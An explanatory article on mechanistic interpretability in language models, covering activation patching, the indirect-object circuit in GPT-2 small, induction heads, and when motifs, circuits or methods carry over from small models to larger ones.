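# Motifs, Circuits and Methods: Three Kinds of Transfer in Interpretability Claims

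## Circuits, components and why small models are studied

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained neural network do and how they produce its outputs. Much of the most detailed work concerns small language models, above all GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Companies now deploy models that are orders of magnitude larger, and researchers who study the small ones hope that their findings carry over. "Carry over" can mean that an abstract pattern of computation recurs in the larger model, that a particular mechanism recurs with matching parts, or that the research technique still works.

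### The transformer as a running sum

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose structure suits analysis part by part.

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this accumulating vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and one layer can affect a later one only by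 adding something that the later one reads.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position it gives weights to the current and earlier tokens (in the jargon, it "attends" to them), combines what it reads there according to those weights, and adds a transformed version at its own position. Separate matrices fix where the head attends and what it copies, so a researcher can study the two apart. An MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a small conventional network that works on each position by itself. For one layer of GPT-2 small, which has twelve heads per layer, the arithmetic is

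new stream = old stream + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂ + m

where each h is the output of one head and m is the output of the MLP block, which reads the stream after the heads have written to it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by one more matrix to get the logits. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write the output of Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, as a sum over its heads and MLP blocks. Treating the rescaling factor as a constant gives each component an additive share in the logit of every word, and one run of the model is enough to calculate all the shares. The shares capture only direct effects, so a head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the logit of "Mary" and still matter a great deal because a head in layer 8 uses its output.

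Researchers speak of circuits because of indirect effects like these. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied image models, defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a coarser version for language models, with whole attention heads as the nodes. In that sense, a circuit is a set of components and connections in one model that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task.

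### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

To find out which components matter for a task, researchers interfere with them. In activation patching they replace a component's activation, meaning its output on a given input, with the value it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure goes like this:

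1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP block with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other MLP blocks.

The two prompts share grammar and subject matter, so a shift towards "Paris" points to a component that handles the landmark's identity. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would pick out components that handle the language of the text. A patching result always concerns the difference between the two inputs, on prompts like the ones the researcher used.

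If a patch leaves the output unchanged, that does not necessarily show that the relevant information was somewhere else. *PatchLens* (2026), a preprint that explains these techniques to non-experts, gives this usual reading, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where it fails. In their example, a component C produces the right answer only when two earlier components, A and B, both carry the right information. Copying the correct activation of A into a run on the wrong prompt changes nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying a wrong activation of A into a run on the right prompt breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one produces the right answer, and breaking either one does nothing. The direction of the patch therefore determines what the experiment can find.

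Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution to show what the model loses. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value inside a network, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy, so they used mean ablation instead. If a head writes "Mary" into the stream, for example, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated random names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs there but removes which name it is.

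Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task when everything outside the circuit is disrupted. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They run the model on this sentence but replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is faithful on that example. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree, and they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

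### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The sentence about John and Mary comes from indirect object identification, a task that later work has treated as a standard test case. Two names appear in the first clause, one of them appears again as the giver, and the model should predict the other. Wang and colleagues, at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, chose this task because a short procedure solves it: collect the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

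How well GPT-2 small does this depends on the measure. The team generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and compared the logits of the two names. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56; a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, though, because the model also assigns probability to other words that could follow "to".

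GPT-2 small scores lower on a stricter test. In the preprint *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted a success only when the model's first word was the right name, and it succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. They call this figure consistent with the earlier paper, but the two measure different things, because the right name previously had to score higher than only one other name, not the entire vocabulary. The stricter score also depended on which object the prompt named. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255.

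The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, records at the word after the first "John" (here "and") that "John" came before it, and the induction head at the second "John" attends to that record. Induction heads ordinarily help a model continue a repeated sequence by raising the logit of "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit their output instead points to a position, which surprised Wang and colleagues, who did not work out how that part operates.

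At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and read the information that earlier heads wrote there. They write it into the name movers' query, the vector that determines where a head attends. As a result, the name movers attend less to "John" and mainly to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
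| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
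| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

(The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their classes only loosely.)

The analysis went in the opposite order, from the output backwards. Its main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced value reaches only one chosen target and the rest of the model computes as before. This identified the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on. The proposed roles were also tested separately. For the name movers, the test applied the matrices that determine what a head copies to the residual stream at a name. That same name was among the top five logits in more than 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head.

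The S-inhibition heads allowed a finer experiment, because they could be passing on either the repeated name itself or the place where it first stood. The team patched in outputs from sentences in which one of these signals was reversed or random. A simple formula fitted the results with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. When both signals were reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position of the name to avoid evidently matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

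With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's performance. But ablating all three name movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by just 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, which shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness even when parts are missing. This led to a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but an automated search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the full model's original logit difference.

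The paper also left the MLP blocks running throughout and did not explain what they contribute, although the model fails the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are ablated together.

The circuit yields a prediction that can be checked against the model's outputs. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted before John gives the drink, the wrong name scored higher than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John lowered the rate to 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found such examples by chance, without knowing the circuit.

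### Why work began on small models

Much of the reason for studying small models is that they have fewer components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all, while Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120. The gap is wider for path patching, which concerns pairs of components. The small model has roughly ten thousand pairs of heads, and the large one has about thirteen million.

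As models grow, the more accurate circuit-finding methods need more runs, and each run takes more compute. Tigges and colleagues switched to a faster approximation for this reason, but still left the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their circuit search. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran all 300 of their prompts through GPT-2 small and recorded the activations in about ten minutes on a laptop.

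Access also matters, because patching a model requires reading and overwriting its activations, which in practice means having its weights. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and the Pythia family of models. Pythia includes 154 saved checkpoints per model, so researchers can also watch a circuit form during training. Lieberum and colleagues could study Chinchilla because they worked at the company that owned it.

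Some researchers started with even smaller models. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They said they had made little progress with MLP blocks and called the omission a major weakness. Their stated aim was to find simple patterns that they could later apply to larger models.

Wang and colleagues defend the narrow focus by comparing GPT-2 small to biology's model organisms, species studied closely for lessons that apply to other species. Biologists have a reason to expect shared machinery in a fruit fly and a human because the two share ancestors. Two language models trained from scratch share an architecture, a training objective and perhaps much of their text, and whether that is enough is an empirical question. A small model also can't be used to study an ability it lacks. On multiple-choice questions with four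 options, Lieberum and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time.

### The universality hypothesis and the word "motif"

The model-organism argument assumes universality, which Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 as the speculative claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". It is the third of three claims in their essay, which compares them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

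"Zoom In" offers only thin evidence, which it calls anecdotal, for the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. It reports two kinds of low-level feature, curve detectors and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in several image models, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but correlation can mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for the body of a dog will tend to fire on the same pictures. According to the paper, establishing the hypothesis for circuits would require finding the same features over several layers in several models and then showing that the same weights connect them.

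According to the essay, if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and use it on every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer from model to model and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

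Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a transformer layer is arbitrary. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small again from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9, rather than another head in that layer, to be a name mover. A hypothesis about what recurs across transformers therefore has to be stated in terms of something other than head numbers.

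One candidate is the "circuit motif", an abstract pattern that turns up in many circuits. Olah and colleagues took the word "motif" from systems biology. In one of their examples, an image model detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then merges the results into a detector that responds to both. The pattern isn't specific to dogs. They suspected that studying motifs might matter more in the long run than studying single circuits.

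The term "motif" has a stricter meaning in network science. *Network motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr, Alon and colleagues, *Science*, 2002) defined network motifs as patterns of connection that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomised networks. A well-known example from gene regulation is the feed-forward loop, in which one gene acts on another both directly and through a third. The paper reports motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering, with different motifs in food webs than in the gene networks of a bacterium and of yeast. IEEE's reference entry, also titled *Network motifs*, spells out that the definition is comparative, so the same pattern can be a motif in one network but not in another.

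In biology, a network motif is a pattern of connections that occurs more often than it would in randomised networks. Interpretability researchers kept the idea of recurrence but dropped the comparison with randomised networks. They also added roles to the pattern, so a motif in a transformer is an abstract arrangement of roles and connections, such as "one head marks the previous token, and a later head attends to the mark". Different circuits in different models can implement the same motif with different heads. Because this definition has no built-in baseline, anyone who reports the same motif in two language models still has to show that randomly chosen heads would not have fit it equally well.

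## Three claims: the motif recurs, the circuit recurs, the method still works

Definitions of universality differ in how much similarity they require. Olah and colleagues wrote of "analogous" circuits, while *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines universality as several models developing the same features and circuits. In the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features, circuits and motifs separately and treat universality as the link between circuits and motifs.

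Suppose a researcher has established something about a source model, M, and says that it transfers to a target model, M′. That can mean any of the following:

- The motif recurs: one description of roles and connections, fixed in advance, holds for components of M and for components of M′.
- The circuit recurs: every component of M's circuit has a counterpart of the same kind in M′, with the same role, the same connections to the other counterparts and about the same causal weight.
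- The method still works: a stated procedure, run afresh on M′, gives results that pass the checks it passed on M.

A component's causal weight is how much performance changes when a researcher removes or replaces the component. The motif claim is close to what some researchers call weak universality, and the circuit claim is close to what they call strong universality.

### The motif claim

One example of a motif is "one head marks the previous token, and a later head attends to the mark". To show that it recurs in M′, a researcher has to find a head for each role, show that the later head reads what the earlier one wrote, and show that removing these heads does more harm than removing random ones.

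Refuting the claim that some set of components in M′ fits the description takes more work than proving it, because a researcher must rule out every candidate set instead of finding one that fits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ran such a search for a simpler claim, about how few heads are enough to carry the answer when a model identifies the indirect object. They ran the model on one sentence, replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a second sentence that has a different answer, and checked whether the model now gave the second answer. In GPT-2 small, they tested all 10,440 single heads and pairs and found that none was enough. The smallest sufficient set had three heads. (The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues had to meet a different requirement, faithfulness.) GPT-2 small has about 481 million sets of five heads, so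 for a motif with five roles a researcher can usually report only that a search failed.

It's not enough that M and M′ give the same answers. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical input–output behaviour, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell these two apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Their general result is a lower bound on the number of trials that it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism:

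trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted error rate, and D* is the information per trial that distinguishes the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. With an error rate of 5% and a D* of 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, as it is for the looped network when we observe only inputs and outputs, no amount of data is enough. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives an example from language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters that compare numbers. It reports a consistent circuit structure within the Qwen family, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal, and qualitatively different implementations in other families.

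The motif claim also needs a description that could turn out false. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that any model has a trivial one-step description, "compute the output from the input". Under that description, all models that solve a task share a motif. Someone who chooses the description after looking at M′ can always make it vague enough to fit, so the definition above requires fixing it beforehand.

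A motif gives the researcher a hypothesis about what to look for in M′, but not where to look. Sun and Toneva hope to save researchers more work. If a test could show that a small and a large model share an algorithm, researchers would only have to interpret the small one. Their test, called congruity, makes variants of each model that should preserve its algorithm. It then checks whether a model's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If they are not, the score is close to 1. The test measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other.

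They tried it on networks whose algorithms they knew because they had written them. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They hard-coded six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. The sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average with one another and 0.01 with the counting solutions.

For pretrained language models, this saves less work than it seems to. Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the circuit, so they relied on circuits that earlier researchers had found in every model they compared, including the large ones. A positive result would save researchers the work of explaining what the large model's heads do, but they would still need to find those heads first.

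### The circuit claim

A circuit claim is stronger than a motif claim, so there are more ways to refute it. M′ may lack a component for one of the roles, have the components but not the connection, or have both but depend on them far less. He et al. repeated their search on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differ from one another only in their random starting weights. Exactly one pair of heads was enough in each of these models, while GPT-2 small needed three heads, so the minimal sets cannot correspond one to one. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate. But the number of heads needed depends on the success rate the researcher requires. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five models need two heads and others need three.

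Causal weight is hard to compare across models because it depends on what else the researcher removes. In the preprint *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for name movers in Pythia 1B by picking the five heads that attend most strongly to the right name relative to the wrong one. Removing them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and Xu concludes that these heads accompany the answer without causing it.

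That conclusion may be too strong. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers also has little effect, because of the backup heads, but nobody concludes that those name movers do nothing. Xu's data suggest something similar for Pythia. Removing the top S-inhibition heads caused a 33-point drop, and removing those heads together with the name movers caused a 53-point drop. A fair comparison would run the same combinations of ablations on both models. The preprint also calls for caution because it reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%.

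A matched circuit gives the researcher a list of components to act on. To suppress a behaviour in M′, for example, they could intervene directly on the counterparts of M's heads. But someone has to identify those counterparts first, and if the two models were trained separately, that takes a search in M′ much like the original search in M.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

The search is necessary because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up their outputs, so their order makes no difference. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows this in terms of the weights. Each head has four matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and output, and moving all four together to another slot in the same layer leaves the layer's computation unchanged. Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million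 ways, so across its twelve layers GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁰⁴ versions that behave identically and differ only in how their heads are numbered. Which one a researcher gets depends on randomness at the start of training. Layer numbers are more meaningful, because a head can use only the outputs of earlier layers.

Comparing the matrices directly doesn't solve the problem, because a head's query and key matrices can change in ways that cancel out and leave its attention the same. Even the number of heads in a role is partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that one head is equivalent to two heads that have the same attention pattern and split its output, say 30% and 70%. If M has the single head and M′ has the two, the heads can't be paired one to one, even though the computation is the same.

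Two models can therefore have "the same head" in the strict sense, such as head 9.6 in both, only when they share a weight history. Two checkpoints from one training run do, and so do a base model and its fine-tuned versions. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a test of which heads matter when two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, answer from the text they are given. Disabling heads one at a time identified the eight that mattered most in each base model. Every fine-tuned version tested shared at least seven of its top eight with its base model, and all the 3-billion versions shared all eight. The ranking covers single heads, so it is evidence about matching components and not about the connections between them.

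For models without a shared history, a researcher needs another basis for pairing components. Trott lists five and treats function as the minimal standard. Researchers can also pair learned features instead of heads. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a tool that learns features jointly for two vision models. According to the abstract, a few hundred shared features per model pair typically recover 89–98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. Because the tool creates the pairing through joint training, this is weaker evidence that the models' own components correspond.

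### The method claim

When a method transfers, both the procedure and its checks carry over. Xu's procedure scores every head by how strongly it attends to the task-relevant position, takes the top few (often five), replaces their outputs with averages and measures the loss. The check is a matched-random control, which repeats the ablation on ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Xu ran this on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each and summed up the result: "The recipe ports across pipelines; the specific circuit it identifies does not."

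*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a more thorough control for a candidate set of five heads. It compares the candidates with 1,000 random sets of five from all 144 heads, and then with 1,000 sets that have the same number of heads in each layer as the candidates but include none of them. Xu's results for a model called OLMo 1B show why the layers have to match. The task was to continue sequences such as the days of the week, and removing the five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. All five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on average. The model evidently needs that layer for almost everything, so the large drop is weak evidence about the chosen heads.

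A method fails to transfer when its results on M′ are no better than those of the random control. It also fails when it misses a mechanism that is present, but testing for this requires a model whose mechanism is already known, such as the hard-coded networks of Sun and Toneva.

A researcher who reuses a method doesn't have to invent the procedure, but does have to redo the rest of the work, as Lieberum and colleagues did when they applied established techniques to Chinchilla 70B. That work includes finding where in the model to look. Wilam (2026) compares two code models in *What, Where, and How*, another single-author preprint, and concludes that any technique tied to a layer number needs relocating for each model.

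Trott gives two reasons to ask whether motifs or circuits recur, even if automated tools make it easy to analyze each new model from scratch. Knowing what makes two models alike is itself a goal of the research, and a large stock of single-model results would need a common vocabulary. The question also matters in practice, because an automated search that finds nothing in M′ is hard to interpret unless the researcher had some reason to expect a result.

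### What follows from what

A matched circuit implies a shared motif. If the components correspond in role and connections, a description of M's circuit without the head numbers holds for both models. But two models can share a motif without having matching circuits. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads, continues repeated sequences by a mechanism similar to the transformer's, with slight differences. Mamba has the motif, but it has no heads that could correspond to M's.

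Method transfer doesn't imply that the motif or the circuit recurs, because a sound method can show that two models work differently. Congruity showed this for the sorting and counting networks. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Zhong and colleagues also found differences between trained networks, where different starting weights can lead to qualitatively different circuits for modular addition.

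The method we use affects whether we can find out if M′ contains a motif, but not whether it does. Each of the three claims can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, but only six are possible because a circuit can't recur without its motif. In the last three rows of the table below, the method fails, so only someone who built the models or has a better method could know whether the motif and the circuit recur.

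| Motif recurs | Circuit recurs | Method works on M′ | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Real: Qwen2.5-3B and its fine-tuned versions, with the same eight most important heads |
| Yes | No | Yes | Real: continuing a repeated sequence in a transformer and in Mamba |
| No | No | Yes | Constructed: M sorts and M′ counts, and congruity tells them apart |
| Yes | Yes | No | Constructed: M′ is M with its heads reordered, and the procedure looks heads up by number |
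| Yes | No | No | Constructed: M′ has two heads for every role, either of which is enough, and the procedure removes one head at a time |
| No | No | No | Constructed: M sorts and M′ counts, and removing any five heads ruins M′, so ablation cannot single out a set |

The last three rows can look the same to a researcher who has only the one procedure. In each, the chosen heads do no better than random ones, which can tempt the researcher to report that the mechanism is absent.

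Xu came close to this situation with a task in which the model reads that one person lives in Paris and another in Rome, then completes a sentence about one of them. In Pythia 1B, removing the five heads that the procedure chose raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so those heads had been hurting performance. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, as many heads do in models of this size. When Xu excluded heads of that type and chose again, removing the new five lowered accuracy by 16 points. Pythia did have heads that supported the task, but the original procedure had missed them.

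The repair did not carry over to OLMo 1B. The five heads that the unrepaired procedure chose in that model also attend mainly to the first token, but removing them lowered performance by 27 points. With such heads excluded, removing the next five lowered it by less than 1 point. Someone who developed the repaired version on Pythia and then ran it on OLMo would have found nothing, even though OLMo relies heavily on the excluded heads for the task. Xu's remedy is to ablate the chosen heads one by one as well as together, which separates those that help the task from those that hinder it.

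### Moving a vector from one model to another

Researchers also speak of transfer when they use an object made for one model in another. The object is usually a direction in activation space, such as a probe or a steering vector. Researchers use a probe to score whether a concept, such as positive sentiment, is present in the text. They add a steering vector to the activations to push the model's output towards the concept.

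A direction from M doesn't fit into M′ as it stands, since the two models' activations can have different lengths and their coordinates have no common meaning. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a preprint, therefore fitted linear maps between the models. They ran neutral text through both and estimated a map F, plus a constant, that predicts the activations of M′ from those of M, and a separate map R for the opposite direction. A steering vector v then becomes Fv. A probe has to go the other way. To score an activation h′ of M′ with M's probe w, one translates h′ back into M's terms and scores the result:

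w · (Rh′) = (Rᵀw) · h′

The probe to use in M′ is therefore Rᵀw. The constants don't matter, because they cancel for a steering vector and shift all of a probe's scores equally.

Sadeghi and Becker tried this for truthfulness and sentiment with three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, which random guessing would do half the time. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. If the target's own probe ranks 90% of pairs correctly, a moved probe that keeps 85% of the above-chance performance ranks 84% correctly. Moved steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

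Others have used such maps to move steering vectors from small models to larger ones, which would save the effort of making the vectors on the large model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes this for steering vectors in general. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a response from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

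A moved vector that works is evidence that both models encode the concept along directions that a linear map can align. Sadeghi and Becker note that moving a vector tests what the direction does in the target, not whether the two representations are identical. Success also isn't evidence for a shared motif or circuit, because different heads could compute the same sentiment signal by different steps. If the vector fails, the problem may be the map. Moving a vector also differs from method transfer, in which the researcher would collect labelled examples, run them through M′ and compute a new vector there. Someone who reports that "steering transfers to larger models" could mean that the moved vector works or that the method does.

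## Testing whether a motif recurs: induction heads

In the motif with the most evidence behind it, one head marks the previous token and a later head attends to the mark. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks. In the main follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for it in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

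### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and the word "Mrs" comes up again some sentences later. If we treat each word as one token, the text has the form A B … A, and "Dursley" (B) is a sensible guess for what comes next. Two heads produce that guess:

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the token before was "Mrs".
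2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the position marked "preceded by Mrs", so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies what it reads there to the output, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

The two heads have to be in different layers. A head sets its attention between two positions using only what the stream holds at those positions, and before the first layer the stream at "Dursley" holds nothing about the word before it. Transformers with a single layer never form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by supplying the missing information. They trained models in which each position's key, the vector that a head compares with its query, is a mixture of its own key and the previous position's:

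new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models with this change became much better at predicting tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. Ordinary one-layer models show little of this difference.

The team also saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The output is the same, but no head has marked the previous token, so a model that used only this mechanism would not fit the motif as worded above.

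### Scoring a head on random tokens

Tracing this mechanism through the weights is hard in models with MLP blocks, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens. The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on anything it memorised in training. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

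Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a simple version of the prefix-matching score. They generated 50 random tokens r₁ to r₅₀, repeated them once as r′₁ to r′₅₀, and averaged the head's attention from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence:

score = (1/50) · Σ attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

They then averaged over 1,000 such sequences. For a worked example, take just four tokens, "cup river seven glass", repeated once, and an invented head:

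| Token in the second pass | Where an induction head should attend | Attention there |
|---|---|---|
| cup | the first "river" | 0.9 |
| river | the first "seven" | 0.8 |
| seven | the first "glass" | 0.6 |
| glass | the second "cup" | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 3.2, so the score is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the positions so far would score (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) / 4, or about 0.16. In the 50-token version, there are between 51 and 100 positions to attend to, so the same head would score only about 0.014.

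The copying test matters because some heads pass the prefix-matching test but don't copy. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that attend to the right token and then lower its logit. A survey that measured only attention would count these as induction heads. Other heads pass both tests and do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model scores 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying (on a scale from −1 to 1). When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, this head attends to the word whose translation comes next.

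A high score identifies a head that can fill the second role in the motif. It doesn't show that the head relies on a previous-token head, because the GPT-2 mechanism would score just as well. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the roles more directly in two-layer models without MLP blocks. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to the first token of the text and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, which still left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

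### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had no MLP blocks. Another series ranged from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The researchers saved copies of every model during training. In each copy, they measured the heads' prefix-matching scores and how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

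"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured prediction by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. After the models had seen roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this gap rose abruptly to about 0.4, which makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, in every model with more than one layer. Individual predictions also changed as the mechanism would suggest. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

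The paper grades its own evidence for two claims, that induction heads account for some of this improvement and that they account for most of it:

| Share of the improvement | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

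The grades are lower for the large models because the team ran its more than 50,000 ablations only on the small ones. The team estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head in turn grows with the 1.33rd power of model size, so a model a thousand times larger needs about 10,000 times the compute. For the large models, the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests mainly on timing, and the team had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each model.

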